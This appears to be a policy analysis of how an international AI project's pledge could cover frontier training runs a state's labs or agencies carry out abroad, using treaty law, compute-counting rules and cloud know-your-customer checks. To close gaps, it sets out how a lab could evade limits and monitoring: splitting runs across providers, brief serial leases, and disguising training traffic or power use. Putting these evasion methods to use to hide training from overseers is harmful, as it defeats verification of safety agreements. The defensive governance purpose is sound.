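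H's responsibility depends on its own commitments. Under Article 16, a state that helps another break an obligation is responsible for its help only if it is bound by the same obligation, knew the circumstances and meant to help. H has made no commitments, so it can knowingly host a run by E's defence ministry without being responsible under Article 16. If H were a member of the project, it would be responsible for its part. Article 16 doesn't cover a private run by L, because H would be helping a company rather than another state.

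A run that counts as E's own act is a breach only if E promised not to do it. E's pledge forbids large runs "on its territory", so a run by E's intelligence service in H would not be a breach, even though it would be E's act. The Court held in the Srebrenica case that the main duties in the Genocide Convention, which have no territorial limit, apply to a state wherever it acts. A pledge that "E will not carry out" frontier training, with no mention of place, should likewise cover E's agencies almost anywhere. But if E lends an agency to another state, and the agency works under that state's exclusive direction and uses that state's public powers, its conduct counts as the other state's. The pledge does not cover private firms unless the treaty includes them.

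A duty of prevention is one way to hold a state responsible when others commit the act. The International Court of Justice did not attribute the Srebrenica killings to Serbia, but it found that Serbia had violated its separate duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide, because Serbia had influence over the killers and did not try to use it. The duty required reasonable efforts, not success, and it extended beyond Serbia's borders as far as Serbia's influence did.

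No established rule of general international law obliges states to prevent frontier training, so a treaty would have to create the duty. The other members could then hold E responsible for ignoring L's run without proving that anyone in E had ordered it. The remedy might be weak, though. Bosnia received a declaration but no money for Serbia's failure to prevent the massacre, because the Court could not be sure that Serbian efforts would have stopped it.

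### Treaties that cover private firms

Treaties in other fields already require states to deal with private conduct. The table shows how those clauses would read if they covered a frontier training run instead of a weapon, a space mission or a bribe.

| Treaty | Operative words | Effect on L, which directs the run from E | Effect on S, which L registered elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV | "under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere" | E must forbid and prevent L's part in the run | Applies only if S is under E's jurisdiction or control |
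| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII | "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality" | E must forbid the run and make it a crime for its citizens even in H | Applies to S's staff who are citizens of E, but not to S as a company |
| Outer Space Treaty, Article VI | "authorization and continuing supervision" | E must license and supervise L, and answers for the run | Depends on whether S's run is a "national activity" of E |
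| OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, Articles 1, 2 and 4 | "in whole or in part in its territory" | E must be able to hold L liable, because L acts partly in E | L is liable for using S as an intermediary; S is liable only for what it does in E |

The biological weapons treaty, as reprinted by the National Academies Press, obliges each state to "prohibit and prevent". Passing a law is therefore not enough, and E would have to take steps to stop runs like L's. The difficulty is the word "its" before "control". L, a private firm, controls S, so E could maintain that nothing S does is under E's control. E would then deal with L and leave S to the country where S is registered.

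A 1999 draft protocol to the same treaty, from the BWC Ad Hoc Group, shows how a reporting duty can miss offshore sites. It would have required each state to declare certain facilities "regardless of the form of their ownership or control", but only those on its territory or in another place under its jurisdiction or control. If an AI treaty used the same rule, H would have to declare the data center if it were a member, but probably no state would have to if H were not.

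The chemical weapons treaty requires states to pass laws that bind individuals and companies, according to the OPCW, which oversees it. States must also extend their criminal law to what their citizens do abroad, but this extension covers only "natural persons", meaning human beings. Under a similar rule, L's engineers who were citizens of E would still be bound if they moved to H, but L could get around the rule by having S hire foreigners to direct the run from H.

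Many states have been slow to pass even this limited rule. According to OPCW (2024), 131 states, or 68% of the members, had adopted it in full 27 years after the treaty took effect. 153 had a complete ban on chemical weapons in their law, so at least 22 had the ban without fully extending it abroad. These figures depend on government reports. When OPCW (2025) updated them, 136 states had replied to its request, and it generally left the status of the others unchanged. An AI project could avoid the delay by requiring each state to pass the rule into law before joining.

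Of the four, the space treaty ties the state most closely to its firms. States bear "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", including those of "non-governmental entities", according to the text in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*. Völkerrechtsblog's *129 words and the weight of worlds* describes two readings of this. Under the traditional reading, which fits what states do in practice, a state is responsible for all its private space activities. Under the other, it is responsible only for those that the general rules already attribute to it, which would bring back the effective control test and mean that E was not responsible for most of what L does. An AI treaty that borrowed the clause would need to rule out the narrower reading and define "national activities", which the space treaty does not do. Without a definition, E could deny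 that the run was its national activity, and S's country could just as easily claim it.

The bribery treaty deals best with intermediaries. The OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* covers bribes that a company pays "directly or through intermediaries", and it requires states to make companies liable as well as people. Under a treaty on this model, L could not avoid liability by acting through S, and L's log-ins from E would give E's courts the territorial link they need.

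The convention's rule on nationals abroad is less strict, because a state must apply it only if it already prosecutes its nationals for offences committed abroad. The OECD's commentaries set a standard of "functional equivalence" between members' measures, without changes to the basic principles of any legal system. An entrant that doesn't prosecute its nationals for crimes abroad could therefore leave its law as it is, and L could send its engineers to H.

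The treaties also differ in what puts the state itself in breach. The UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention* describes Article IV as a requirement to take national measures, and the chemical weapons and bribery treaties work in much the same way. If E passes a serious law and enforces it, E has complied even if L still gets away with a run. On the traditional reading of the space treaty's clause, E would be in breach as soon as L's run crossed the threshold, whatever E knew. That would be harsh on an honest entrant with weak regulators, but the other members would not need to prove what officials in E knew or ordered.

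## How must a pledge be worded to follow the user?

A treaty can make E answer for its private firms, but it must also specify which training runs count as theirs. E's pledge defines them by location, which leaves out L's run in H. A better pledge would use some other fact to connect a run to E. The candidates are where the chips are, where the company using them registered, where its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) has its headquarters, who actually controls the run, who pays for it, and who receives the trained model.

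### Six tests of coverage

The *place of the chips* is the easiest test to apply because inspectors can check it by visiting the building. It covers everyone who trains in E, including foreigners, but nobody from E who trains abroad. Covering foreigners is sometimes a mistake. If a lab from another member state rents chips in E with its own government's permission, E breaks its pledge by hosting the run.

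A test based on *place of incorporation* counts a company's runs wherever the chips are. L's runs count because it registered in E, which anyone can confirm from a public register. But setting up a new company costs very little, and the test misses S, which L registered in a third country. It also wrongly covers companies that registered in E only for its tax rates and have their owners, staff and chips elsewhere.

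The *headquarters of the ultimate parent* test covers S, because the chain of subsidiaries ends in E however long L makes it. (How large a share makes one company the parent of another is a question for ownership checks.) The test misses firms outside L's group, such as a contractor or a company that a law firm holds for L, and it doesn't fit a ministry, which has no parent company. It can also cover real foreign businesses. For example, if a conglomerate from E buys a lab in member state M and lets the existing managers run it, E is in breach when the lab trains a large model, even with M's approval.

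Under a test of *actual control*, L controls a run if it decides what the chips compute, can start and stop the job, and has power over the weights (the model's parameters). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, treat control over the weights as a possibly important factor in deciding who has modified a model. The test covers L when it works through S, and a ministry when it works through a contractor. It doesn't cover a run that L orders from an outside firm and leaves that firm to manage. Outsiders will find the test hard to apply, because most of the evidence is in L's files. If control is defined loosely, the test would also cover cloud operators, who can stop a job, and investors who can veto a lab's budget.

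*Who pays* is easier to prove, since payments leave records. This test covers L when it funds S and when it hires an outside firm. L can avoid it by paying in shares or chips, or by finding a foreign partner to fund the run. Read literally, the test would also cover a pension fund in E that owns shares in a foreign lab, and even people in E who subscribe to a foreign chatbot, since their fees help pay for the next model. It should therefore apply only to payments for a particular run.

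A test based on *who receives the model* covers an outside firm's run for L no matter who paid, but it applies only after the model exists. L could also leave the weights in H and use the model over the internet, so the pledge has to count private access as receiving. It also needs an exception for models that anyone can get on the same terms. Otherwise, anyone in E who downloaded a published foreign model would put E in breach.

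The table applies the tests to five cases. All the chips are in H. S, the independent firm and the contractor are foreign companies, and only S belongs to L's group. The researchers' new firm has foreign investors and no ties to L.

| Test | L rents in H | S owns chips in H | An independent firm trains for L and hands over the weights | An agency of E buys through a contractor | Researchers from E move abroad and found a firm |
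|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the chips | No | No | No | No | No |
| Place of incorporation | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Headquarters of ultimate parent | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Actual control | Yes | If L directs the run | If L directs the run | If the agency directs the run | No |
| Who pays | Yes | Unless S raises its own money | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who receives the model | Yes | If L gets the model | Yes | If the agency gets the model | No |

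E's present wording fails in every case. No other test covers the first four cases without conditions, though payment comes close. Control, payment and receipt work well as alternative tests, where meeting any one is enough. To escape all three, L would have to give up directing the run, funding it and receiving the model, which would leave it little reason to want the run. Incorporation and parentage are still useful as presumptions. A run by any company in L's group would count as L's unless L proved otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the party that has the files.

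None of the tests covers researchers who emigrate, and mostly that is right. E could forbid its citizens to train frontier models abroad, just as parties to the chemical weapons treaty must forbid their citizens to make chemical weapons abroad, but E could not keep a pledge that made it answer for every emigrant. A staged departure is different because L still supplies the run and receives the result. This would happen if forty engineers left L in the same month with L's code and their new firm gave L an option to buy the model. The pledge can cover this case by treating code, data and staff as forms of payment.

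An invented clause combining these points might read: "E will not carry out a frontier training run anywhere outside the project. E will prohibit and prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from directing such a run, supplying money, chips, code, data or staff for it, or receiving the model, directly or through others."

### What a draft treaty and the AI Act do

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a full treaty text. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects AI far beyond human ability to wipe out humanity if companies build it with present methods. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other states would join later. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require reporting and approval above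 10^22 FLOP. It would separately limit post-training, the further training of an existing model, to 10^23 FLOP.

The ban starts at a hundredth of the level in E's pledge. About 325 H100s could reach the ban's level in 90 days, and INF Tech's chips in Jakarta could reach it in about five. A treaty at this level would require tracking far more leases than E's pledge would.

In the article on training, each state promises not to conduct such runs itself and not to permit them by "any entity within its jurisdiction". The first promise doesn't mention place, so an agency of E that trained in H would be in breach. The draft defines twenty terms, but not "jurisdiction". L has its offices in E and is within E's jurisdiction on any reading, so E would have to stop L from directing the run. S is a harder case, because E could argue that S is within the jurisdiction of the country where L registered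 it. E could also argue that an independent firm that trains a model for L is outside E's jurisdiction, since the article doesn't mention paying for a run or receiving the model.

The draft's article on research is much broader. It bars states from assisting prohibited research, including by funding, procuring, hosting or providing chips. Scher and colleagues explain that this list is for work divided between countries, such as when a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. L's arrangement is very close to that, but the list applies only to research. Adding the list to the article on training would close most of the gap.

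The gap would matter less in the treaty Scher and colleagues envision, because they expect nearly every state to join. H would then have its own duty to stop the run, which a project with ten members can't count on. States outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips from members, but they could still rent monitored chips in member countries unless members banned that too.

The EU's AI Act instead applies to companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever the companies are established (*Article 2*). The place of training makes no difference. According to the European Commission, a company that has someone else develop a model and then markets it is the provider, so L would still be the provider if it hired an independent firm to develop the model. Even if L supplied the model only outside the EU, it could become the provider if a customer built the model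 into a product for the EU market, unless L had clearly ruled out EU use in advance. In that case, the customer would become the provider.

A lab that never sells its model can mostly stay outside such a rule. The Commission does count internal use that is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. But E's intelligence service could keep a model for work outside the EU, and L could use one only for its own AI research. The Act also doesn't ban large runs, but requires providers of the largest models to assess risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

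The market test is therefore a poor way to define a breach, but closing members' markets to any model trained in violation of the pledge could be a good penalty. It would hurt a commercial lab, though not a ministry.

### Counting a model's total compute

A pledge that covers L can still fail if L can divide the work. Suppose training L's model takes slightly more than 10^26 FLOP, and L splits it into four consecutive jobs with different providers. Each job uses a little over 8,000 H100s for 90 days.

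| Job | Place | Work | FLOP | Model's total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R's capacity in H | First half of pre-training, the large initial stage | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | A second country | Second half of pre-training | 2.5 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| 3 | A third country | Generating synthetic (machine-made) data and training on it | 2.5 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^25 |
| 4 | A data center in E | Reinforcement learning | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.01 × 10^26 |

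If the limit applies to each run, L has carried out four lawful runs, one of them in E itself. If it applies to the model's total, L exceeds the limit about four days before the end of job 4. Each provider has seen only about a quarter of the work, so L must be responsible for adding it up. The running total should also stay with the weights when they are transferred.

L knows its plan from the start, so a pledge can require L to declare it early. The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run begins, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the total will pass the EU's threshold. Under the same rule, L would have to declare all four jobs at about the time it started job 1.

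The jobs could also run at the same time, with the four sites exchanging updates. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect states that want to evade a ban on large runs to spread training out covertly, for example across sites with 5,000 chips. L could instead train four models separately and merge their weights. The Commission's method adds up the compute behind all the merged weights, so this would not help L.

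Scher and colleagues set their limits per training run and give no rule for adding successive runs together. Their lower limit on post-training makes it harder to evade the limits by splitting the work. If E's project multiplied all the draft's thresholds by 100, the post-training limit would be 10^25 FLOP, and job 4 would be illegal on its own. L would have to cut the later work into smaller pieces, and any piece above 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. L could still avoid both limits by making the pieces small enough. A limit on the model's total compute removes the incentive to split.

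The pledge also needs a rule for which compute counts toward the total. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports disagreement over whether to count only pre-training or also later improvements and the everyday running of the model. The Commission's general rule for the largest models counts all compute that contributes to their capabilities. That rule is a sensible starting point for a pledge, but some details need changing.

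The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding good outputs and penalizing bad ones. The model first has to produce those outputs, often many for each task, and this can take much of the compute. A pledge should count the compute used to produce outputs as well as the compute used to update the parameters. Otherwise L could leave out a large part of job 4.

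The Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data the lab throws away. If a lab generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because a provider may be unable to tell it from other public material. This exemption makes sense for data L finds online, but L could also use it to exempt its own data by publishing it first. A pledge should count all synthetic data that L generated or ordered, public or not.

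The Commission also leaves out the compute used to train a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one (distillation). Counting every parent would be impractical, since many labs distill from models they didn't train. But a pledge should count any parent that L trained or paid for. Otherwise L could use 9 × 10^25 FLOP on one model and 9 × 10^25 on its successor without passing the limit.

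Under the Commission's rules, later fine-tuning by the same provider, or by someone acting for it, counts as part of the same model. An unrelated company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. This threshold determines who has to do the paperwork and would work badly as a limit on training. L could take another firm's model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and add 2.9 × 10^25, which is just under a third. The resulting model would have been trained with 1.19 × 10^26 FLOP in total, and L would not count as its provider.

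Counting all the compute ever used on a model would be too strict. If a foreign lab published a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a university in E could not fine-tune it. An allowance for published models would solve this. Scher and colleagues set their post-training limit at a tenth of their main one, partly because nobody can recall public weights but large modifications can still be prevented. A tenth of E's limit would be 10^25 FLOP, and this allowance should cover the total compute a user applies to that model.

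The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a lab that reports 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP might have used almost 1.3 × 10^26. A project that accepts the same error should require declarations from about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP, because 30% more than that is the 10^26 limit. The Commission also counts every operation equally, however many bits the numbers have. Scher and colleagues count the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Under either rule, L's operations on 8-bit numbers count in full.

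Any fixed number will also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the compute needed for a given level of capability has historically fallen to a third of its previous level each year. If that continues, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. Their draft lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately, but the governing council has to agree for a change to last beyond 30 days. A power to update is not always enough, though. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the Commission had not committed to changing the EU's threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to. A pledge could instead lower the limit every year unless the members vote to keep it.

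### What an entrant should declare

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues for a project with a legal or practical monopoly on developing AGI (AI that can do most mental work as well as people). Even a state that joins such a project in good faith might have labs and agencies that already hold large amounts of compute abroad, and the other members need to know how much before they share anything.

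*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides compliance checking into showing that declared uses of compute follow the rules and showing that there are no undeclared ones. An initial declaration helps with both because it gives inspectors a list to start from and makes an unlisted lease a breach in itself. The other members then have to prove only that L had the chips and that E didn't list them, not what L was computing in H.

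The draft treaty's register is a useful model, but it fits rented chips poorly. States would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to list their chip clusters by location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial number. L could finish its 90-day run before the list was due. Updates would follow every 90 days, so a lease that began just after one update and ended just before the next might never appear. The draft also requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips, but renting chips doesn't move them. The register covers only clusters within a state's jurisdiction, which E could read as excluding chips that L rents in H.

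An entrant's declaration should therefore come before entry, cover both owned and rented chips abroad, and include every lease that was active at any time since the last update. For each lease it should give

- the provider, any reseller, and the company that signed;
- the person or agency that decides what the chips compute;
- the number and type of chips, and the site;
- the start and end dates, with any options to extend or expand.

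L may not know the serial numbers of rented chips, so the declaration shouldn't depend on them. The minimum size should apply to a user's total. If the rule exempted each lease below 1,000 H100-equivalents, L could get its 32,500 chips through 33 small contracts.

### Leases that run for years

A lease of five to seven years signed shortly before E applies would still be running long after E joined. Exempting existing contracts, the simplest concession, would ruin the pledge. A lease on 32,500 H100s is enough for about 20 runs of 10^26 FLOP if it has five years left, and 28 if it has seven. The exemption would also give entrants a reason to sign as many leases as possible before joining.

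Forcing L to cancel its lease would be too strict, because L might owe the provider years of rent and E might have to compensate L. The pledge can leave the lease in place and restrict only what L does with the chips. L could keep paying rent and either use the chips to serve finished models to customers and do smaller training runs, or sublet the capacity to the project. Extensions and additional chips would count as new leases. L would also have to ask its provider to release usage records to the project. If the provider refused, L would have a fixed period, perhaps a year, to transfer or end the lease.

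Runs already under way need a separate rule. L should declare them before entry, count the compute already used, and either stop each run below the limit or hand it over to the project. The draft treaty treats any further training of models that predate it as post-training, which has the lower limit. This prevents a state from using an old, half-trained model to get around the ban.

### Agencies, laws and remedies

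When E's defence ministry works through a contractor, the other members may be unable to prove that the run was the ministry's. E can avoid this problem by promising that no public body will buy large amounts of compute, or a custom-trained frontier model, unless the contract names the real user and binds every subcontractor to the pledge. One office would keep a list of these contracts. For secret contracts, the project might accept a small group of cleared inspectors, much as the draft treaty allows special methods for sensitive sites.

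E's own law binds private firms, and a pledge between states doesn't automatically change that law. E's legislation should make it an offence for people and companies to direct, supply or receive a prohibited run. It should also let officials demand a foreign subsidiary's records from its parent in E. Scher and colleagues expressly require states to pass whatever laws they need to punish restricted research, but their article on training only requires states to ban the runs. The project should check that E's law is in force before E gets access to shared chips or research.

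Remedies designed for chip owners don't always work on tenants. Under the draft treaty, a state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the governing council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. L has no hardware to give up, so the equivalent would be an order to end the lease and either place the weights under the project's control or delete them under supervision. The project could also suspend E's access to shared chips and research until E complied.

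The draft allows cyber and military action as a last resort, including against states that never joined. This is a particularly bad option for rented compute, because an attack on a data center in H over one tenant could cut off every other customer in the building. The council also acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. A smaller project should exclude the accused state from the vote.

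E could also leave. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a 12-month notice period in which the departing state must cooperate while the others make sure it doesn't keep the capacity to build superintelligence. L's lease would allow four 90-day runs in that time. The limits and the duty to declare leases should therefore apply until the last day of the notice period.

### Does broad wording claim power over other states' firms?

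The invented clause covers runs by foreign companies, on foreign chips, in foreign countries. H might object that E is regulating H's data centers. The country where L registered S might object that S is its company, and could even forbid S to obey E. If every member made similar claims, one run could be subject to orders from four or five governments.

The clause follows the user largely because it requires E to restrain people under E's own jurisdiction, without giving it authority over R, the operator or H. E already has the power to give L such orders. The run's location matters only for describing what L may not help with. The EU similarly regulates the supply of models on its market without claiming control over the places where companies trained them.

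The case for a parentage test is weaker when the foreign company is more than a front. If S has its own managers, raises its own money and trains a model for customers in its own country, the test would still make E responsible, but E could act only by telling L how to vote its shares. S's home state would have good reason to call that interference. Parentage should therefore be only a presumption, which L could rebut by showing that it didn't direct or supply the run and won't receive the model.

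Members whose claims overlap need a rule for which one takes priority. The state from which someone directs the run could take the lead, and the others would hold back as long as it acted. A run that one member had approved under the project's rules would not put another in breach, so E would no longer be responsible for the independent lab in M that its conglomerate bought.

An honest government might still hesitate to guarantee the conduct of firms it can't fully monitor. The project could hold E strictly to its promise for its own agencies and require it to make reasonable efforts for private firms. The other members would then have to show that E had failed to pass the law, collect the declarations or act on a warning.

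## Would cloud know-your-customer rules catch a training run?

Even if a pledge clearly covers L's run, the other members still have to learn about the run, and neither L nor E may want to tell them. The cloud operator in H has usage records and usually has no reason to keep the run secret. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would require the operator to check who its customers are, keep records and report some of them. The rules would probably catch L's run if L signed one large contract with an honest provider in a country that applied them. But L can avoid each of those conditions. The United States also proposed detailed rules of this kind in January 2024 but never put them into effect.

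### From banks to data centers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) drew on banking rules, which require banks to identify their customers and those customers' owners, watch accounts and report suspicious activity. They proposed that the US government put similar duties on companies that supply computing power for AI, but only for customers whose total use passes a threshold. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the level of models such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train, so that only a handful of customers would face the checks. Government and industry would then review it regularly, because better training methods could make smaller runs dangerous.

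The provider can measure a customer's use from its own bills. Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, and chip-hours convert into FLOP. L's 32,500 H100s use 780,000 chip-hours a day, or about 70 million in 90 days. The bill doesn't show how hard the chips worked, but it does give an upper limit. At full speed on 16-bit numbers, 10^26 FLOP takes about 28 million chip-hours, which L reaches on day 36. At the more realistic 40% of full speed, L gets there on day 90. Egan and Heim recommend warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and a provider that assumed full speed would issue them on days 18 and 29. (If L trains on 8-bit numbers, the upper limit doubles and all three full-speed dates come twice as early.)

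The provider should know about L's run before it starts. A customer who wants thousands of scarce chips has to book them in advance, and an order worth tens of millions of dollars usually involves the sales team. The provider would then collect S's registration documents, the names of its directors and beneficial owners, and a general statement of what the chips are for. It would check these against government registers and later watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose.

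The provider would also report customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government. Egan and Heim list possible signs, including unclear funding, large data flows to or from a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than leading models need. A young company like S with no visible income might meet the funding sign. Its data flows to E would count only if E were on the list of countries of concern, and a state that has just joined a friendly project probably wouldn't be. A project would need its own profile that includes any large customer with links to an entrant.

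Heim and colleagues give providers four roles: securing models against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers are doing, and enforcing rules by cutting off access. For a pledge, records would help the members reconstruct L's run afterwards, and verification would let them test what L had declared. Enforcement matters most during the run, because the operator can stop the job even if E does nothing, though the operator would need a legal duty or a contract term that allowed this.

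### The US proposal of January 2024

In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, drafted rules to carry out two presidential orders. The January 2021 order dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to new ones. The October 2023 order added the training of large AI models and stricter duties for foreign resellers.

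Suppose the operator in H is the local branch of an American cloud company, and R is a foreign reseller of its capacity. The draft would have worked as follows.

**Customer identification.** The operator would write a program for checking customers and certify it to Commerce every year. For each foreign customer, it would record the name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses used to reach the account. It would keep these records for two years after the account closed. It could choose its own methods of checking if they gave it a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. The internet addresses might be the most useful item in L's case. L's engineers log in from E, so the addresses would link the account to E even though it belongs to a company registered elsewhere, unless the engineers routed their connections through another country.

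The checks would extend to the customer's beneficial owners, defined as individuals who own at least 25% of the customer or have "substantial control" over it. Because the definition covers only individuals, if L's shares were widely held, S could answer every question honestly and name L's chief executive without naming L.

**Resellers.** The operator could deal only with foreign resellers that ran a program to the same standard, so R would have to check S. If Commerce asked for R's written program, the operator would have ten days to produce it. If the operator found faults and knew that R hadn't corrected them, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

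**Training reports.** R would have to report a transaction that could result in a foreign person training a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. R would have 15 days to tell the operator, and Commerce would receive the report within 30 days of the transaction. If L started training on the day S signed, a third of the run could be over by the time Commerce received the report. The report would give the customer's details, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the measures protecting the finished model. The draft set no FLOP threshold and left Commerce to publish the technical conditions later.

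The duty to report would depend on the provider's "knowledge", which the draft took to include awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance of the facts. So R couldn't avoid the duty by never asking what S wanted 32,500 chips for. The draft also covered payment in kind. In one of its examples, an American company invests in a foreign lab partly in cloud credits, and has to report if it has reason to believe the lab will use them to train a large model.

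The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher. At the price Datasection charged in Osaka, a run of L's size costs about $87 million, so the penalty could reach $174 million. Willful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

Industry groups objected to the draft rules. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, called them too broad and said there was little evidence they would work. The first complaint is fair, because the draft's definition of infrastructure as a service included services such as domain name resolution, which have nothing to do with AI training. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rules could affect between 25 and 1,837 American companies. Rules aimed at AI training could cover only the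 much smaller number of providers with thousands of AI chips.

Whether the rules work depends on whom they are meant to catch. ITIF, a Washington think tank, doubted in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that they would stop Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that used valid accounts and stayed hidden for a long time. That is a strong objection to KYC as a defense against hackers, who need little computing power and can steal someone else's account. It is much weaker for frontier training, because L can't use 32,500 chips for three months without the provider noticing.

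Commerce appears to have neither finalized nor formally withdrawn the proposal by December 2026. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, listed it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to collect training reports and the detailed mandate on resellers. He left in place the 2021 order, which he had signed in his first term. Commerce could still use that order to require identity checks, and perhaps some checks by resellers, since it also mentions customers who sublease capacity. If Commerce revives the proposal, it may now have to separate the rules under the two orders, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had asked.

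### Recognizing training without reading the customer's data

A provider can learn who S is from identity checks, but S can lie about what it does with the chips, for example by claiming to run a chatbot for businesses. The provider can test this claim without opening S's files, because training a model uses the machines differently from serving a finished one.

| Signal | Typical of a large training run | What could mislead the provider |
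|---|---|---|
| Chip type | Thousands of identical top-end chips with fast connections | Companies serve finished models on the same chips |
| Cluster size | One tightly connected block, because the chips must keep exchanging results | A lab can spread a run over several sites |
| Duration | Nearly all the chips stay busy day and night for weeks | Large batches of other work can do the same |
| Network traffic | Heavy, regular traffic between chips and little with the outside world | Reinforcement learning spends much of its time producing outputs, as a chatbot does |
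| Power | High demand that rises and falls as the chips compute and wait together | A lab can run dummy calculations to smooth the pattern |

Most of this information already exists. Egan and Heim point out that a customer normally specifies the type of cluster and its connections when ordering. Power is also easy to measure at this scale. L's cluster would draw about 35 megawatts if it used as much power per chip as OpenAI did at the end of 2025.

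The signals are more useful together than alone. A chatbot service exchanges data with its users all day, and demand usually falls at night. If S's chips worked at a constant rate for three months and sent almost no data out of the cluster, the provider would have good reason to doubt that S ran a chatbot. Reinforcement learning and producing synthetic data are harder to identify. The chips spend much of their time generating text, as they would for customers, but the text stays inside the cluster. The provider could easily mistake this for a lab using a finished model for its own research.

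There is less evidence that the signals are accurate than there is support for collecting them. Egan and Heim left the use of network traffic to future research. Heim and colleagues were optimistic about existing data, but they were forecasting how future tools would perform rather than reporting a measured success rate, and they listed resistance to evasion among the unsolved problems. A test on ordinary customers wouldn't show whether the tools resist evasion, because ordinary customers don't disguise their work as L would.

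Even a good classifier would produce many false alarms, because frontier training is rare. A hypothetical provider might have 500 large customers, five of whom are training frontier models. If its software detects 95% of the training runs and wrongly flags 5% of the other customers, it will raise about five correct alarms and 25 false ones. That accuracy is enough to decide which customers to question, but not to accuse a state of breaking a treaty.

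A project could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring a report on any lease above a certain size, whatever the customer says it is doing. S would then have to show that it wasn't training. Confidential computing protects data even from the provider while the chips process it. Heim and colleagues think that, with more research, it could let customers prove facts about a job without revealing the code or data. At present, it mainly makes it harder for the provider to check anything.

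### Splitting the work among providers

L could again split its training into four jobs of about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, each with a different provider. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, none of the jobs would reach it. Even a provider that assumed its chips ran at full speed would count only about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would trigger the 50% warning but not the 80% one. When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers similarly broke large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring that is now a crime.

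Egan and Heim expected few customers to come close to the threshold, because most would use either far less compute or far more. That expectation was reasonable in 2023, but it is less reliable now that Anthropic, a leading lab, trains most of its models with less than 10^26 FLOP. A lab with efficient methods can split a training run into fewer pieces and still go unnoticed, and it may not need to split the run at all.

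The obvious remedy is for providers to report customers above a lower threshold to a shared body, which would add up the totals for each owner. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, providers would report leases equivalent to about 3,250 H100s or more for 90 days, assuming the chips run at 40% of full speed. L would then need at least 11 providers to avoid being reported. The number of reports would be manageable. If all of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in leases of this size, there would be about 6,200 such leases at a time. The real number must be far smaller, because many companies use their own chips and many leases are smaller.

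A threshold based only on FLOP would still leave a gap. L could rent 32,500 chips from one provider for eight days, then copy the partly trained model to the next provider and continue. At the same 40%, each provider would count less than 10^25 FLOP, and 11 or 12 of these leases would complete the run in about 100 days. Few providers would want to rent out so many chips so briefly, but L could offer a high price. The reporting rule should therefore also cover any customer that uses more than a certain number of chips, however briefly.

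Antitrust law may restrict pooling because cloud providers are competitors, and a shared list of their largest customers could help them fix prices or take business from one another. Egan and Heim recommend that the US authorities publish guidance on what providers may share, and note that these authorities have already accepted the sharing of information about cyber threats.

They also suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies compare encrypted lists and learn only which names appear on both. This keeps the other customers' names private, but the basic form doesn't add up anyone's compute. It also fails if L appears under four different company names, so the providers would first have to identify the owner behind each name.

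A shared body that held the owners' names and their compute totals would work better, but its files would show which labs were preparing large models and roughly when they would finish. Spies and rival companies would want that information. As a compromise, providers could submit the names in coded form, and the body could decode a name only once that owner's total passed the threshold.

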